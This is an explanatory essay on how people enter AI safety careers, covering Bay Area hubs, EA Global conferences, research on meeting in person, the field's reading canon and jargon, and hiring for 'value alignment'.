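In August 2026, a participant in Constellation's Generator Residency, a three-month programme for people who organise AI safety projects, published an account of that summer. The writer found that in the Bay Area it was easy to work, live and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the same field. It bothered a close colleague that he had picked up so many gestures and speech rhythms from those around him that someone else could tell who had influenced him. The writer also noticed that the summer had changed whom they talked to, what they talked about and which careers seemed reasonable.

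The writer was mostly glad of this. People who already understand why someone cares about AI risk are easier to collaborate with, and their company makes an odd career less lonely. The writer also thought that a lot of valuable work probably happens because the people involved live and work near one another. (The account also describes burnout among residents, which belongs with the costs of living this way.)

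The change in what seems reasonable may matter more for careers than any single introduction. Leaving a secure job to work on AI safety looks reckless to most people's parents, but ordinary at a dinner where four of the six people have done it. Someone who has been at that dinner is more likely to apply for a fellowship, while someone equally able who has only discussed the idea with a sceptical family may never apply. An employer could judge every application fairly and still not notice this, and a study that compared only applicants would miss it too, because the second person isn't among them.

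One summer in one building is weak evidence for all that, and the writer acknowledged that Constellation is an intense place and that other high-pressure fields may have the same effect. The writer planned to interview people in AI safety about their families, partners, old friends and former colleagues, and to interview this second group too where possible. They knew the person before the move into AI safety, so they may notice changes that newer friends take for granted.

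### From a spare room to a job

None of these accounts follows one person from a house to a job, but they contain enough detail to construct a plausible example. In this example, a software engineer from Chicago rents a spare room in a Berkeley group house for October. She hears about the room from a friend she met on an online course, who adds her to a housing chat. So far, the only *news* the friend has given her is about a room.

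In her second week, a housemate who tests AI models for a nonprofit complains over dinner that his team has fallen behind on a tool for searching its test records. This is news again, this time about work that no job board lists. She also gets *context*. She learns what the team is trying to catch and what it tried last year, and realises that her old job, spotting fraud in payment records, involved much the same problem. By the end of the evening she can describe her experience in words the team would recognise.

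On Thursday the housemate signs her in as a guest at his office and introduces her to the team leader at lunch. He has never seen her code, so he can't fully endorse her, but he can say that she is pleasant and asks good questions. That probably gets her twenty minutes of the team leader's attention. The team leader then offers her two weeks' paid work on the tool. If she does it well, the team leader, whom she didn't know when she rented the room, becomes the first person in the field who can truthfully say that she is good, and can hire her or recommend her to the organisation on the next floor.

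A public notice about the task, with a page explaining the problem, could have replaced the dinner. The lunch is harder to replace, because a team leader who gets two hundred replies can't spend twenty minutes with each person. Many foreigners would also have to turn down the task, because visitors can't do paid work in the United States without a visa that allows it. An engineer from Nairobi might get as far as the lunch and then have to decline.

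Most acquaintances don't lead to work, but people in a hub make a lot of them. If each new acquaintance independently had a 1% chance of leading to a paid task, someone who met 30 people in a month would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, chance of getting at least one, while someone who met three would have about a 3% chance. The 1% is invented, and the chances aren't really independent. People who share houses and offices hear about the same openings, so the thirtieth acquaintance in Berkeley probably adds much less than the first.

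### Already known, or known because they were there?

Perhaps able people get invitations because others already know their work, and would have found good jobs without ever eating lunch at Constellation. This explanation fits many of the real cases better than the engineer's story, which makes the shared office look decisive. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* introduces its 2024 group with people such as Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI. The centre did not discover Sevilla, and a programme that admits only people who already work full-time on AI safety cannot have brought them into the field, though it may well help them once they are there. The complaint that Lightcone produced few collaborations except between old acquaintances also fits this explanation.

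However, a video producer who founded a fellowship at Mox wrote that changing career to AI safety would have been at least three to five times as hard without Mox. The comment appeared under Mox's fundraising appeal, and the producer can't know how their career would have gone otherwise. But the producer was new to the field, and a place like Mox can make the most difference to newcomers.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. A researcher may earn a first invitation with a good paper and then become better known because of the people she meets there. To get a rough idea of how much those meetings add, offices that issue keycards could compare the date of each person's first visit with the dates of their first publication and first job in the field. If nearly everyone had published or worked in the field before visiting, the offices are mostly admitting people who are already well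 regarded. If many visited first, access may have helped, although some of them may already have had a good reputation in private, which these dates wouldn't show.

Comparing people who got a room by chance with people who missed out by chance would give better evidence of whether living in a group house affects a career. When the Lodge was full in August 2022, it had to turn people away regardless of how good they were. Those people were probably similar in ability to people who asked in a quieter month, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the room mattered. A house with two suitable applicants for one bed could get the same information by tossing a coin, if both agreed to report what they were doing two years later. A single house would take many years to produce a useful sample, but a dozen houses keeping the same records might do it sooner.

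The closure of Lightcone was a larger accident of the same kind. In March 2023 everybody with access lost it at once, whatever their ability, while people at Constellation kept their desks. If access matters, the Lightcone group should have found fewer new collaborators and jobs over the following year than before, relative to the Constellation group, but the gap between the groups should have changed little if reputation matters more. FTX's collapse a few months earlier complicates the comparison, because it may have hurt Lightcone's independent researchers more than Constellation's salaried staff. Some of the Lightcone group also moved straight to FAR.Labs, so anyone making the comparison would need to know who ended up without a desk.

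## What do conferences do for a career that an application cannot?

People who can't move to Berkeley or London can still visit for a weekend, and many schedule their visit around EA Global, a series of three-day conferences on effective altruism. Attendees spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the organisers choose the speakers and decide who gets in, while members of the movement run the smaller regional versions, called EAGx.

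The conferences cover global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, but people in AI safety use them to hold work meetings. MIT FutureTech, a university research group, took eight people to the London conference in May 2026, where they met Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the funder Longview Philanthropy (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

### A weekend at EA Global

A job seeker first has to apply for a place. The Centre wants to know how well applicants understand the movement's ideas and what they plan to do about them. One person reads each application, consults colleagues if it is borderline, and sometimes looks the applicant up online or contacts a referee. According to the Centre's guide to its admissions bar, applicants might fail if they write "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" with no details or sign of relevant experience, or if they mainly hope to meet like-minded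 people. Since 2024 the Centre has required less familiarity with effective altruism from experienced people, so someone who has run non-profits for fifteen years can get in knowing little about it. A contact helps a little even here, because the Centre would like to know the name of any careers adviser who recommended applying, in case it wants to check.

Once admitted, attendees can use the conference's app to find one another and request meetings. A research lead who ignores emails from strangers the rest of the year comes to the conference expecting to talk to them, and a short meeting commits neither side to anything. An application concerns one post and usually ends in a yes or a no. In a meeting, a newcomer can ask what the team will need next year, or learn that they have been applying for the wrong kind of job, which a rejection letter almost never explains.

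Meeting people at conferences gets easier with practice. *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), a collection of staff memories, describes how Robert Harling, who now runs EA Global, felt anxious at a first conference in 2019 and mostly stayed with friends. Harling booked eleven meetings at a virtual conference during the pandemic, and by 2022 other people were asking Harling to meet.

People who don't want to request a meeting can go to office hours, where someone experienced talks to whoever turns up at an announced time. The coworking day at Mox also had office hours, and its guests included people from a project for AI whistleblowers and from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Attendees and local organisations arrange their own dinners, parties and office visits in the days around a big conference, so a newcomer may only hear about these from somebody they met at the conference.

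Volunteers have an advantage over other attendees because the organisers see them work. Angelina Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, and Amy Labenz, who directs the Centre's events, wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later Labenz asked whether Li would consider joining the team, and Li has worked at the Centre since. This is an endorsement in the sense used earlier, earned through a weekend's work. But a collection of staff memories includes only people who got jobs, and most volunteers presumably did not get one through volunteering.

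### Counting people and connections

The EA Global conference in London in June 2025 had 1,596 attendees, the most of any EA Global up to then, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* (February 2026) reports that 2,943 different people attended at least one EA Global in 2025, 28% more than the year before.

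Most people who apply get in. The Centre approved 84% of the 3,460 applications it received for 2024, compared with 68% of 1,414 in 2019. It suspects that many suitable people never apply because they think the bar is high, but we can't tell how many from the acceptance rate. When a reader suggested admitting nearly everyone, the Centre replied that far more unsuitable people would then apply, chance conversations would get worse and senior professionals might stop coming. This worry is reasonable, since newcomers come largely to meet senior professionals, but nobody has tested it.

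Rejection from an effective altruism conference can hurt more than rejection from an ordinary trade conference. One commenter on *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* had applied to four programmes with long, personal forms and felt that an unsigned rejection was a judgement on their values, even if nobody meant it as one. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stresses that its decisions are not verdicts on anyone's commitment.

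Since 2018, attendees have reported more than 155,000 "meaningful connections", or eight or nine for each of roughly 18,000 attendances. These figures are self-reported, and people who enjoyed the weekend may be more likely to fill in a survey. Harling reports in *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) that 523 people, about a third of those present at the 2025 London event, rated their willingness to recommend it, with an average score of 9.07 out of 10. Harling also thought it likely that more than 10,000 meetings took place that weekend.

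These numbers don't show which acquaintances later offer someone a job and which never write back. The Centre recently hired an evaluator, who said in early 2026 that measuring career changes was a top priority but that they were still learning the job.

Like the fellowships' figures, a count of jobs would need a comparison group. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested five-day workshops meant to get early-career medical researchers working together. Participants liked the workshops and formed 12 new teams, a clear success by the usual standards of such events, but a comparison with people left out at random found only modest evidence of any benefit.

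### Invited workshops and open conferences

Some of the field's events are much harder to get into. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the FAR.Labs office, runs alignment workshops where invited researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2024 it also housed the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together senior computer scientists and governance experts, according to FAR AI's *Head of Events (Safe AI Forum)* (2024). The Centre for Effective Altruism now has its own team for AI events aimed at experienced people. Hardly anyone finds a first job at events like these, and a junior researcher who is invited probably already has an endorsement.

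Strangers who have a paper get a better chance at open academic conferences, such as NeurIPS, a large machine-learning meeting, and the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Reviewers at the main machine-learning meetings judge papers without seeing who wrote them, which few AI safety employers do with applications. A newcomer whose paper is accepted can present it to people who would not have answered their email.

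The drawback of large conferences is that newcomers can find it hard to meet people. Political science has a similar tradition of large open meetings, and one in 2025 drew more than 5,600 people to over 1,500 panels, according to the American Political Science Association. At an event of that size, nobody has set the weekend aside for newcomers, and someone who has no paper to present and no friends there can easily spend four days just listening.

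### Does meeting in person make people work together?

Researchers outside AI safety have tested this more carefully than anyone in the field has. In early 2012 Harvard Medical School offered grants for work on medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three identical evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes standing beside a poster of their own idea or walking round to discuss other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all the participants' posters and contact details, so two people from different rooms could look each other up, but they hadn't had the same chance to talk as people who shared a room.

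Pairs from the same room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16% for pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. That is a 75% increase from a very low base. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so anyway. The eight extra pairs include at most 16 people, or 4% of the participants, and with numbers this small the result was only just statistically significant.

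The booklet did much the same job as EA Global's directory, but it could not replace meeting people in person. "There are limits to what a database can convey," Boudreau said in Northeastern University's *Why one researcher is putting science and innovation under the microscope*. But merely attending on the same night as someone had no detectable effect.

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed scientists from the same experiment for six years. Meeting led to about 1.2 more joint papers between people who shared some interests, but about one fewer between people from the same field, who may have seen each other as rivals. If AI safety is similar, the engineer from the nuclear industry may gain more from talking to a safety researcher than another machine-learning graduate would.

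A larger test came in August 2012, when a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice, after it had published the programme. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared the people on that programme with those at the association's earlier meetings and at a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead. The cancellation cut a person's chance of later writing a paper with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or 16%. The loss was clear only for co-authors at different institutions, as one would expect, since colleagues at the same institution can meet without a conference.

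The published study found no clear fall in the total number of papers that participants wrote. Some of them apparently found other co-authors. The study therefore does not support the report in Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) that political science had lost 76 papers because of the hurricane. But the hurricane did hurt the papers that people had planned to present. Leite Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, estimated that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

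Small invited workshops can have a much larger effect. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied meetings at which about 60 scientists spent three days in discussion, partly in groups of three or four, and then formed teams to apply for funding. At one meeting, the organisers' software had produced many nearly equally good timetables, so the researchers could compare strangers who shared a small group with strangers who would have shared one under another timetable. Sharing a group multiplied a pair's odds of applying together by 8.7. The amount of time people had spent together made no significant difference to whether their applications won funding.

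### From a collaborator to a job

Based on the Harvard and hurricane studies, perhaps 2 to 4% of people at a meeting find a collaborator they would otherwise have missed, which would be about 40 to 60 people at a conference the size of EA Global London. The number could be higher, since attendees have many meetings and choose whom to see, but these would be collaborators, not employers. Two scientists who get on well can add a joint paper to their plans with little effect on anyone else, whereas an employer with one post has to turn down all the other candidates.

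The hurricane also provides a little evidence about jobs. Universities interview candidates at the political science meeting, and they lost those interviews too. Yet Campos and colleagues note that the same share of candidates found academic posts that year as in the years before and after.

Conferences may still matter for hiring. The universities still had posts to fill, and all the candidates had missed the same event, so nobody had gained an advantage by attending. In a normal year, the meeting might act as a gatekeeper by determining which candidates get the posts without changing how many are filled.

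The experiments are a better guide to mentoring and small pieces of paid work, which a researcher can offer without opening a hiring round.

### A career fair for people outside the usual circles

In July 2026 the organiser of San Francisco's effective altruism group tried to create an event for people who lacked such connections. The organiser had been coaching professionals who wanted to move into AI safety but didn't know where to start. Employers complained that they couldn't find people with industry experience outside the usual fellowships. Sending these professionals to a regional EA conference made little sense if they cared about AI but not about effective altruism. The organiser's retrospective, *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF* (2026), gives an unusually frank account of what worked.

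Mox and BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, supported a one-day hackathon in San Francisco and a career fair six days later. At the hackathon, people built small projects alone or in teams. The event copied Breaking Barriers, a hackathon by the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose staff shared their project ideas, publicity text and a tool for matching teammates. allai.events' *Breaking Barriers to AI Safety Hackathon* (2026) invited anyone who felt "like everyone is ahead of you". Participants didn't need to code, and the organiser gave generalists and builders priority over researchers, as Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to July* had promised. About 65 people came and submitted 34 projects, which they could then take to the career fair with their CVs as samples of their work.

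Sixteen organisations came to the fair on 24 July, including MATS, Constellation, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety. The organiser guessed that about 40% of attendees came from outside effective altruism, including people from cybersecurity and "trust and safety", which deals with abuse on online platforms. Afterwards, 72% reported some benefit to their plans. Of the total, 56% had gained a new lead or connection, and 16% were pursuing something they hadn't considered before. The average attendee also discovered about three organisations to follow up.

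The fair was evidently good at spreading news but less good at getting people hired. The organiser had put a lot of work into letting employers invite promising people to a short interview straight afterwards, but no employer did. They preferred to assess candidates further through their own application systems, so someone who had impressed an employer at its table still had to apply, though perhaps they could mention the person they had met. The retrospective came out within weeks, too early to count how many people got jobs.

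One comment in the feedback was that the fair had too few roles for its attendees, particularly for the generalists and operations staff whom people in the field say they need. The ten employers who gave feedback rated the fair 3.74 out of 5 on average. Two scored it consistently lower than the rest, and the organiser concluded that fairs are less useful to employers who are already well known, have very specific needs or want a lot of context.

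Even an event for outsiders depended on knowing people. The organiser had met all the speakers and judges beforehand and invited most of them personally. Employers were more likely to sign up after an email from Mox than after one from the organiser. The turning point came when the Center for AI Safety accepted, less than two weeks before the fair. When the organiser fell ill the day before the hackathon, a replacement came through a community group chat. The event would be harder to repeat in a city without such a network.

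Attendees ranked the unstructured conversations above the talks. The organiser nearly didn't hold drinks after the fair, but they turned out to be worth the trouble, and people who hadn't got into the fair could come too.

### People who get less out of conferences

In 2024, 216 people cancelled their EA Global tickets because they couldn't afford to go. For the Bay Area and London events alone, 360 people were refused help with travel and did not attend, though some may have had other reasons and the two groups may overlap. The Centre turned down about 540 applications that year, so cost may have excluded about as many people as the admissions team did. The Centre has since become better at directing its travel money, and people used about 98% of what it approved for London in 2025, compared with 70 to 75% in the past.

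Some people can't attend conferences because they can't get a visa. All three EA Globals in 2025 were in the United States or Britain, so an immigration officer could still turn away someone the admissions team had accepted.

Some people who go to a conference miss the most useful part, the one-to-one meetings, because they aren't used to asking strangers for them. Frances Lorenz, who works on the Centre's events, remembers arriving from Canada in 2021 with no idea what to do and constantly being told to book one-to-ones. Lorenz messaged lots of people and found them keen to help, but also says that networking doesn't come naturally to many attendees. Someone who has learned that junior people wait to be introduced may send no messages and spend the weekend in talks, many of which they could have watched on YouTube.

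The scientists at Harvard didn't need that kind of nerve, because the organisers chose their rooms and put up their posters for them. EA Global already offers "speed meetings", in which attendees talk to several people in quick succession. Organisers who want to help shy newcomers could go further by putting everyone in small groups for the first morning, each with at least one person who is hiring or mentoring.

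## What is a newcomer expected to have read and to know, and is that a fair test?

A highly skilled professional once applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. Shortly afterwards, the applicant went to an EA Global conference and told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." In gergo's opinion, the applicant had lacked context.

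In the post that tells this story, gergo also lists what context includes. It is one field-builder's list, not an employer's hiring criteria, but it gives a newcomer a good idea of what people in the hubs assume others know.

### The reading list

The list contains eight books. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than themselves. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* compares the things that could end humanity or ruin its future, and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* makes the moral case for caring about people not yet born. *The Alignment Problem* explains how AI systems come to do things their makers didn't intend. *Avoiding the Worst* is about futures with suffering on a vast scale. *The Scout Mindset* and *Superforecasting* teach habits of reasoning and prediction, and have little to do with AI. The last, *The Rationalist's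 Guide to the Galaxy*, is a history of the early rationalist community, though gergo isn't sure how many people have read it.

The Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, are most popular among veteran readers of LessWrong. The full series runs to more than 2,000 pages, so newcomers get the highlights.

Candidates should also know of ten people who influenced the field, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and Elon Musk. The list also names four "top opponents", among them Yann LeCun and Sam Altman. All fourteen are men. Candidates should know about events such as the collapse of FTX, and why many people in AI safety now keep their distance from effective altruism. One commenter, Chris Leong, thought the list was too long and doubted that looking up Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, would help anyone get a job.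 gergo agreed and removed Verdon.

The canon has grown since the list came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario that imagines month by month how AI might escape human control, was published that same month. Emily Marais, the web designer who wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, entered the field after YouTube recommended a video about *AI 2027*. A professional in her fifties commented under gergo's post in January 2026 that she had started with *AI 2027* too, and would never have considered a job in the field a year earlier. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another obvious addition.

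None of this reading is very hard to get through. If the eight books average 300 pages and a person reads 40 pages an hour, they take 60 hours, or six weeks at ten hours a week. Someone in Nairobi can read them as easily as someone in Berkeley. But gergo also counts volunteering, meeting people at conferences and writing on the forums as context, and those take much longer and are easier in a hub. Peter Drotos, the commenter from the hardware industry, felt his lack of context most when he tried to gain some, because careers advice and regional conferences expected applicants to have a good deal already.

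### What the words mean

The list has 22 entries for concepts, although "x-risk" and "existential risk" are the same thing. Four of the terms show what fluency involves.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last weeks or months, and a slow one would last years. The difference matters because governments can do very little in a few weeks.

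*Updating* means changing how strongly one believes something when new evidence arrives. The idea comes from a rule in probability theory, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Somebody who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance puts the odds at 1 to 4. If they see a result that would be twice as likely if a fast takeoff were coming than if it weren't, the odds become 2 to 4, and the chance rises to 33%. People rarely do the calculation in conversation, but they expect one another to think roughly this way.

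A *crux* is a belief that would change someone's conclusion in a disagreement if they changed their mind about it. Something has *moral patienthood* if its interests matter for its own sake. Most people think a dog has it and a toaster doesn't, but they disagree about AI systems.

Suppose a researcher says over lunch, "I've updated towards a fast takeoff, and that's my crux on regulation." The researcher means that recent evidence has made them think a sudden leap in AI is more likely, and that if they became convinced the change would take years, they would change their mind about whether regulation could work. A lawyer with twenty years in product regulation might have more to say about whether it could work than anyone else at the table, but would first have to ask what the sentence meant.

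David Kristoffersson, the hiring manager who tried to recruit from outside the field's usual circle, would not hold the question against the lawyer. When gergo asked whether candidates needed to know at least some of the terms, Kristoffersson said they should understand concepts such as existential risk and have met the idea that AI might develop very fast, but needn't know terms such as "takeoff speed". Someone interested in the job would probably work out what "moral patienthood" meant. Kristoffersson added that people enjoy using their group's own words, even where standard ones exist, because doing so shows that they belong.

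### Which jobs require it

gergo says context matters less for experimental technical research, for specialities such as information security, and for communications and operations. It matters more for strategy, field-building, theoretical research, management and raising money from the field's own funders. This makes sense because a colleague can check whether an engineer's code works, but a strategist has to choose between organisations and plans, and without context can easily propose something that three groups have already tried. It also fits Drotos's experience that context did not seem to matter in applications for specialised hardware jobs.

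Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, thought that gergo had made senior jobs sound too easy to prepare for. Somebody from quantitative finance or venture capital might have excellent grantmaking skills but would still need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing risk, and what other funders were funding. That could take much longer to learn than the main concepts. A reading list won't supply this knowledge, because much of it is about particular people and organisations. gergo notes that many organisations have never written down their plans for having an effect, even internally.

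gergo expects hiring managers to prefer a less experienced person who shares their outlook to a more experienced one, often older than the managers, with whom they might have to argue about which risks matter most. gergo expects them to assume that older people are harder to persuade, and thinks this is probably true on average.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that this was often plain prejudice. Miller had met many young effective altruists who assumed that older people were closed-minded and difficult to work with. Miller added that showing you shared an organisation's values also meant showing left-leaning politics and atheism, which have no logical connection with AI safety. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not found this. Gruban works for Successif, a charity that helps mid-career and senior people move into work on AI risk. Gruban had needed to learn how younger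 people in the community communicate, but no more than in any other change of field, and thought AI safety nonprofits were less left-leaning than other nonprofits. Gruban had taken some time to realise that being the only person in the room with different views didn't mean being unwelcome.

Two people's experiences can't show how common age or political bias is, and Gruban's job is to help people into the field. But somebody who left because of the discomfort Gruban describes would not be there to comment on the post.

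### Agreeing with the employer

A candidate can understand every argument on the list without believing any of them. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* made this distinction using an ordinary job as an example. They knew their employer's product and customers very well, but thought the product wasn't that good and would probably leave for something better.

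AI safety employers often want candidates to have knowledge and to share their view of which AI risks matter and how urgent they are. The field often calls this shared view "value alignment". gergo lists questions that hiring managers ask themselves, such as whether the candidate worries about catastrophic risks, has thought hard about when very powerful AI might arrive, and would need a lot of persuading about strategy. Kristoffersson cared little about vocabulary but was strict about value alignment, and MATS's mentors also favoured applicants who ranked the risks much as MATS did.

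The best argument for the requirement is a case in which it seems to have failed. Three people left an organisation that forecasts AI progress and went into work that would speed AI up. According to casebash, in *casebash's Shortform*, the harm went beyond the organisation they left. Others had shared information freely with the forecasters, trusting that nobody would use it to profit from the AI boom. A funder considering the organisation's next grant would have to wonder whether it was doing more good than harm, however good its research. casebash concluded that organisations should take more care over whom they hire.

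The argument is serious, but it doesn't support testing people on the canon, because staff at such an organisation presumably knew the books and the vocabulary very well. It also applies much more to some jobs than to others. The commenter who disliked their employer's product could see why a technical fellowship would fear training somebody for a career at an AI company, but thought a web designer or an HR manager was unlikely to make AI more powerful.

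Employers can't observe beliefs, and anyone can claim to worry about AI, so the most convincing sign of concern is one that is tedious to fake, such as years spent on the forums and at the field's events. The same commenter thought that a long history of this kind did predict commitment. But relying on it can easily turn a requirement to agree with the mission into a requirement to have spent years in the community. Marais had been volunteering on two websites for AI safety organisations when people at EA Global London told her that her skills were in demand and that she should now concentrate on being visible and "signalling my alignment".

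### What career changers and employers reported in 2026

In 2026 a small team interviewed 25 people about how experienced professionals get into AI safety. Eighteen were moving into the field from jobs in technology, law, government, healthcare and other areas, and had an average of 15 years' experience. The other seven led organisations or worked in recruitment and training. Thirteen interviewees described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

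The employers had more applicants than they could review properly. One received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Accounts of how long a recruiter spends on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading all 670 would take between five and a half and 56 hours. Applicants also use AI to fit their CVs so closely to the advertisement that the CVs stop being informative. One recruiter had spoken to people who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. Recruiters therefore have good reason to look for something familiar, such as a well-known fellowship.

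Five of the interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested how well candidates knew the community. The answers showed which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had been through and how fluently they used the vocabulary. Three organisations admitted that they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. One employer had asked a recruitment specialist to look for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, but nobody had defined any of these. Nine of the career changers said they didn't know what employers were looking for. One had tried describing the same experience in different ways, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about competence or agreement.

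Candidates who passed the first screening could face a very long process. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. This was more than the candidate would have expected for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know about the earlier work. Seven people felt they could not keep trying.

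Some evidence from the interviews favours the employers. Eight hours of work tests are a burden, but they measure how well candidates do the work, not whom they know. One organisation found that some candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. That is a reason to distrust both impressive CVs from outside the field and familiar ones from inside it.

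The sample is small, and the team recruited most of the career changers through its own earlier article on how the field finds talent, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to come forward. The team also did not separate those who had already found work from those still looking. The five hiring-side accounts are the most valuable part, because employers have little reason to invent an unflattering habit. But the hiring side included only seven people, and their accounts don't show how often a candidate missed out on a job because they hadn't attended a conference.

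### Does knowing the field predict good work?

Psychologists have compared ways of choosing staff for decades, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022). Earlier summaries had often adjusted far too much for the fact that employers only see how the people they hire turn out. The figures below come from the team's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The first column gives the correlation between a candidate's score and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second gives the gap between the average scores of white and Black candidates in the United States, in standard deviations.

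| Method | Correlation with performance | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Tests of job knowledge rank near the top, which supports the employers' case. If a grantmaker needs to know why earlier projects failed, an employer can sensibly ask candidates about those failures. As Sackett and colleagues point out, knowledge also has an advantage over intelligence or personality because candidates can improve it by studying, and an employer can tell them what to study. But the tests in these studies cover what the job involves. A fundraiser may need to know about FTX to answer a donor's questions, but an engineer doesn't need to know about it to write code.

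How employers ask also matters. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a standard. Chatting about which books a candidate has read, then judging by feel whether they "get it", is closer to an unstructured interview. Structured interviews account for about 18% of the differences in performance and unstructured ones for about 4% (these figures are the squared correlations). Structured interviews also have the smallest racial gap in the table.

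The bottom row gives some support to managers who would choose a well-informed thirty-year-old over someone with a long career. Ben West, who hires generalists, complained under Marais's post that the word "senior" in a job title puts off talented young people and attracts untalented old ones. When another commenter objected that this sounded like ageism, West replied that he wanted a word for skill rather than years of experience, and that he had more than twenty years' experience himself. The research supports his distinction between skill and years of experience, but not the idea that older people are worse.

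These are averages over many occupations, and results vary widely. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation for structured interviews would fall below 0.18. Some psychologists also dispute the new adjustments, particularly for intelligence tests. The table doesn't include attendance at the right conferences. MATS could estimate how well that predicts performance, since it knows what its fellows had done before they applied and how their mentors later rated them.

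For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months in the recruiting department of one such firm. More than half of the interviewees ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant how candidates spent their free time and presented themselves. About four fifths used some version of an airport test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded with the candidate. When Rivera showed them invented CVs, a recruiter at a self-described "rough and tumble" law firm turned down a candidate who played lacrosse and squash, while a recruiter at an old-fashioned bank picked the same candidate because of the lacrosse.

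Management research that Rivera cites suggests that staff who share an organisation's values about work tend to be more satisfied, perform better and stay longer. In AI safety, a question about which AI risks matter concerns the work, unlike a question about squash. Recognising a phrase from the Sequences or having been at last year's conference falls somewhere in between. Rivera's recruiters also thought their work needed little specialised skill, which few people would say of AI research.

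The comparison is closest for generalist jobs. Rivera chose to study these firms partly because their applicants had similar qualifications, and culture tends to count for more when candidates look equally good. One of the hiring managers interviewed in 2026 routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go further. A manager choosing among them could easily prefer the one who talks like a colleague and believe they had picked that person for their judgement.

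### Does a shared canon narrow the field's views?

If employers choose people who have read the same books and drawn the same conclusions, the field may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and found that these reinforce one another. A student reads *Superintelligence* in a university group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Their account of how an outlook spreads is convincing, but they don't measure how much the members disagree.

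Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased decisions by systems already in use. They mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors were within safety or within ethics. The two fields are connected largely through a few people, with the top 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between them.

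Most of the concentration in the second figure comes from the shape of the network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes. The gap between the fields is real but moderate. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Judged by keywords, about half of the authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

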